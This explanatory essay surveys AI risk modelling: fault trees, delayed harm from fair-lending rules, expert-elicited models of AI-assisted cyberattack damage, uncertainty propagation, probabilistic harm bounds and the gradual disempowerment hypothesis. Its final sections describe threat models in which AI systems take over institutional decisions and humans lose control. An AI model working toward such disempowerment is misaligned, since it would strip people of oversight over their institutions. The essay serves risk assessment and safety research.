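Evaluators in 2026 cannot observe how AI will affect people who turn 70 in 2086, so they have to estimate it. They also have to estimate harms too rare to show up in a trial and harms without precedent, such as a kind of cyberattack that nobody has yet carried out.

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of a meltdown when very few reactors had ever melted down, but they knew how often pumps and valves failed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the solution to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a disaster into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of faults and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from one fault, such as a loss of coolant,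 and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

Both methods require analysts to list in advance the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is much harder for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

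### A lending rule that lowers credit scores

Harm can also be delayed because a decision changes the people it affects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with a model of a bank that lends according to credit scores. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, and one who defaults loses 150. If the probability of repayment is *p*, the expected change in the borrower's score is

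75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. The change in a group's mean score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change for a borrower with that score. People who get no loan keep the same score.

The bank has a different break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it makes money only when *p* is above 0.8. A bank that only maximises profit therefore never makes a loan that is likely to lower the borrower's score. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank cannot lower a group's mean score as long as its break-even point is higher than the borrower's.

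A fairness rule can change this. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Suppose group B has 800 applicants, of whom 70% have a 0.9 probability of repaying and the rest have a 0.4 probability. Group A has 200 applicants, of whom 20% have a 0.9 probability and the rest 0.5. Without the rule, the bank lends to 70% of group B and 20% of group A.

Under the rule, the bank must use the same loan approval rate for both groups. The profit on a repaid loan is one unit. Each percentage point above 20% adds eight good loans in group B, which together earn 4 units on average, and two risky loans in group A, which together lose 3. The bank therefore raises the rate to 70% for both groups, and group A's mean score falls.

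| Share of group A that gets a loan | Change in group A's mean score |
|---|---|
| 20% (maximum profit, no fairness rule) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +3 |
| 48% | 0 |
| 70% (equal lending rates) | −8.25 |

Liu and colleagues define "active harm" as a fall in a group's mean score, and "relative harm" as a worse result than under the profit-maximising policy. Lending to 40% of group A would cause relative harm but not active harm. Whether the policy counts as harmful therefore depends on the default used for comparison, as it does under the causal definitions of harm.

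They also ran the model on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the mean score of black borrowers. When the loss was ten times the profit, equal lending rates did not lower it, because the bank became more cautious with everyone. Equality of opportunity, a fairness rule that requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group, did not lower the mean score in either case.

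The scores and default rates are real, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, equal lending rates in the example would raise group A's mean score by 12 points instead of lowering it by 8.25. The bank may also underestimate how likely group A is to repay, which would make a rule that increases lending to the group less likely to do harm. A credit score is also only a proxy for a borrower's welfare. A family that defaults on a loan for urgent medical treatment may still be better off for having had it.

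The model covers a single round of lending, and Liu and colleagues expect that over long periods the wider economy matters more than lending decisions. They suggest choosing the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores while limiting how much profit the bank loses. This targets the outcome directly, but it requires predicting how loans will change scores.

The delayed effects of loans on a population can also make a fairer lending policy better for the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study when this happens in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. It can happen if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than rejecting them would. But if the lender measures its losses by the accuracy of its decisions, those losses can also fall because applicants have become less creditworthy, which makes rejections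 easier to get right. An evaluator who saw only the lender's results could mistake this decline in creditworthiness for progress.

### Expected damage with and without AI

The lending model needs only a few numbers, most of which researchers can get from data. For a cyberattack that uses AI, experts have to supply many of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Each model multiplies four factors:

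expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

When a model multiplies several factors, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in the total. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate to 3%, and the damage per success to $250,000, the total becomes $54 million a year.

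Risk modelers estimate the probability that an attack succeeds by splitting it into steps that must all succeed, then estimating the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. With five steps, raising each probability from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the overall probability from 0.33 to 0.59.

Murray and colleagues first used case studies, official statistics and industry data to estimate the damage attackers cause without AI, and had an expert review each model. They then asked how each factor in the models would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then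 discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers used a language model for the other eight scenarios, instructing it to answer as five different experts. On the scenario that the human experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's.

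In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with hypothetical systems that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's output suggested that the tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average by excluding rare, very expensive attacks. At least part of the apparent reduction may therefore come from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

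Their models also leave out improvements in defence and cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of the project, one contributor says the project's main limitation is probably its reliance on two benchmarks, and doubts that people can learn much from benchmark scores about the potential impact of newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the wider method, which can use other evidence, but someone still has to judge how test results translate into attacks.

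GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, has used a similar approach for self-spreading malicious software. In 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, it ran a pilot survey for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the damage in 2026 with and without a certain advanced capability being widely available. When they assumed it was, their median estimate of the probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled, and median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates are conditional, so they could be correct even if the capability never became widely available and the damage never occurred.

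Comparisons of this kind need a baseline. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* gives the example of a threshold where AI increases cybercrime by 10%, which nobody can apply without knowing how much cybercrime there would be otherwise. A world without AI is a suitable baseline for estimating what AI as a whole has added. But a developer deciding whether to release one more model should use a baseline in which attackers can already use rivals' models, which could make the added damage much smaller.

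### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose an expert gives each of the four factors in the ransomware example a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom. The damage would be 10,000 times larger with every factor at the top of its interval than with every factor at the bottom. But if the factors are independent, they are unlikely to be all high or all low together, so the 90% interval for the damage spans less than a factor of 10,000.

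To calculate it, assume that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. On a scale of powers of ten, each interval has a width of 1. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so each factor has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.304. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent variables add up:

standard deviation of the total = √(4 × 0.304²) ≈ 0.608

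The interval for the total is 3.29 × 0.608 = 2 powers of ten wide, so its upper end is 100 times its lower end. With a median of $20 million, it runs from $2 million to $200 million. More generally, with *n* such factors, the upper end is 10^√n times the lower end.

However, the factors are unlikely to be independent. If AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than the expert thinks, it will probably attract more attackers and make each attack more likely to succeed. In the next table, every factor's interval stays the same and only the correlation between the factors' logarithms changes.

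| Correlation between factors | 90% interval for yearly damage | Mean damage | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million to $200 million | $53 million | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | $0.5 million to $760 million | $230 million | 4% |
| 1 | $0.2 million to $2 billion | $1 billion | 8% |

The median is $20 million in every row, but the mean is about 19 times as high in the last row as in the first. An evaluator who reported only the median would hide this difference, and one who assumed independence could greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster. Murray and colleagues partly allow for dependence by drawing the values of all the factors in each simulation from the same expert. They acknowledge that their method still handles extreme losses poorly.

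Experts may also give intervals that are too narrow. Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts who were furthest from the group's average also gave wider intervals, as people should if they realise that they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were probably too confident. This check would not detect an error shared by the whole group. A similar problem arose in nuclear engineering, where a 1978 review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

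An estimate can still be useful when its high end is 100 times its low end. If the estimates with and without AI both assume ten times too many attackers, their ratio can still be right. A company choosing between two protective measures may only need to know which one reduces the damage more.

### Limits on the probability of harm

A developer could try to guarantee that a system will rarely cause harm, instead of estimating harm across a society. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that testing alone cannot guarantee this over long periods because conditions change. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and earlier test drives would then understate the risk.

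In the framework, a verifier instead uses a model of the world to check the system against a formal safety specification. The verifier may prove that the system always meets the specification, or find an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of overestimating them.

But nobody knows which world model is correct. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to limit the probability of harm without knowing this. Their system would consider many hypotheses about the world, work out from the evidence how probable each one is, and look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic. In one version, it chooses the hypothesis for which the product of these two numbers is highest:

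probability of the hypothesis × probability of harm if the hypothesis is true

Suppose an AI agent is about to take an action, and there are three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 3% |

Adding the products gives an average probability of harm of about 3.6%, so a rule that blocked actions above 5% would allow this one. The cautious method selects hypothesis 3, uses its 60% as the upper limit on the probability of harm, and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the true probability of harm will not exceed a limit chosen this way. The proof requires the true hypothesis to be among those the system considers. The method may block many harmless actions, especially when there is too little evidence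 to rule out pessimistic hypotheses.

Both proposals need a harm predicate, a rule that labels each outcome as harmful or not. Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has supplied one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. A simpler proposal, *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), describes how to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans, subject to limits on its delayed impact. It also takes the measure of that impact as given.

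If a specification counts only bodily injury as harm, a verifier could correctly prove that a companion app meets it even though the app isolates a million people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This helps when people disagree about a known harm, but not when nobody has thought of the harm.

A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a high total risk over a long period. If an assistant has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm on each of 300 evenings in a year, the chance that it causes harm at least once that year could be as high as 30%. This calculation assumes that the harm happens on a particular evening, so it doesn't cover gradual harms, such as a friendship that fades over a year.

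### Gradual harm to a whole society

The largest harms that people fear from AI could also be gradual. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe would be a single overwhelming event, such as an attack on humanity by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller ethical and social harms would build up until they passed a critical threshold. If she is right, an evaluator who dismisses each smaller harm as far from existential could miss the danger they pose together.

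*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes one way people could lose influence over companies and governments. These institutions currently need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and voters, which gives people some influence. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions may have less reason to serve human interests. *Who's in Charge?* suggests how the habits of individual users could contribute. If people who rely heavily on AI work more efficiently than people working alone, competition could favour them even if their work reflects human values less well.

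Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for several parts of society:

- In the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the amount they spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.
- In culture, how well AI systems can sway people's emotions, write persuasive prose and create new ideologies, and how much influence they have on their users.
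- In politics, the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much difference democratic processes still make to outcomes.

Only the last of these comes close to measuring human influence. Most of the others measure how much people delegate to AI, which is an exposure, or what AI can do, which is a hazard. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new kinds of financial product.

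*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. The paper uses a scale from 0 to 1 only as shorthand for influence. The scale does not show how influence is divided among people, and someone has to judge which kinds of influence matter. A society in which ten people controlled every AI system might score high even though almost everyone had no influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition, even for military systems. It suggests that long-running studies could detect the process early once the concept is clearer.

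One objection is that people can depend on a technology without losing control to it. They depend heavily on electricity, for example, yet can still vote for a government that changes how their country generates it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that AI systems, unlike power stations, make decisions, and could come to advise voters, write policies and run the ministries that carry them out.

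Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. The paper argues that they are unrealistically simple because they leave out how technology develops within a society. People can strike, sue, pass laws or refuse to use a product, and any of these could slow or reverse the process. This is a good reason not to extrapolate a rise in delegation indefinitely, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the fear is that such responses will stop working as institutions come to need people less.

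A test of the hypothesis would have to distinguish successful delegation from lost control. Suppose a city uses AI to draft its budget. In the first year, councillors change 30% of the proposals, and ten years later they change 2%. The AI may have learned what they want, or the councillors may no longer understand the budget. An evaluator could insert deliberate errors into some drafts and record how many the councillors find. She could also check whether the budget changes after voters elect a council with different priorities, and whether city staff can still produce a budget without AI.

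It would count against the gradual disempowerment hypothesis if places that delegated a great deal to AI kept passing such tests for decades, or if public opinion affected policy there as much as in places that delegated little. Supporters could always reply that society has not yet reached the critical threshold. To make the hypothesis testable, they would need to say in advance how much delegation should produce a measurable loss of influence, and by when. They would also have to choose a level at which people could still reverse the process, because a test that detected disempowerment only once it was permanent would come too late.
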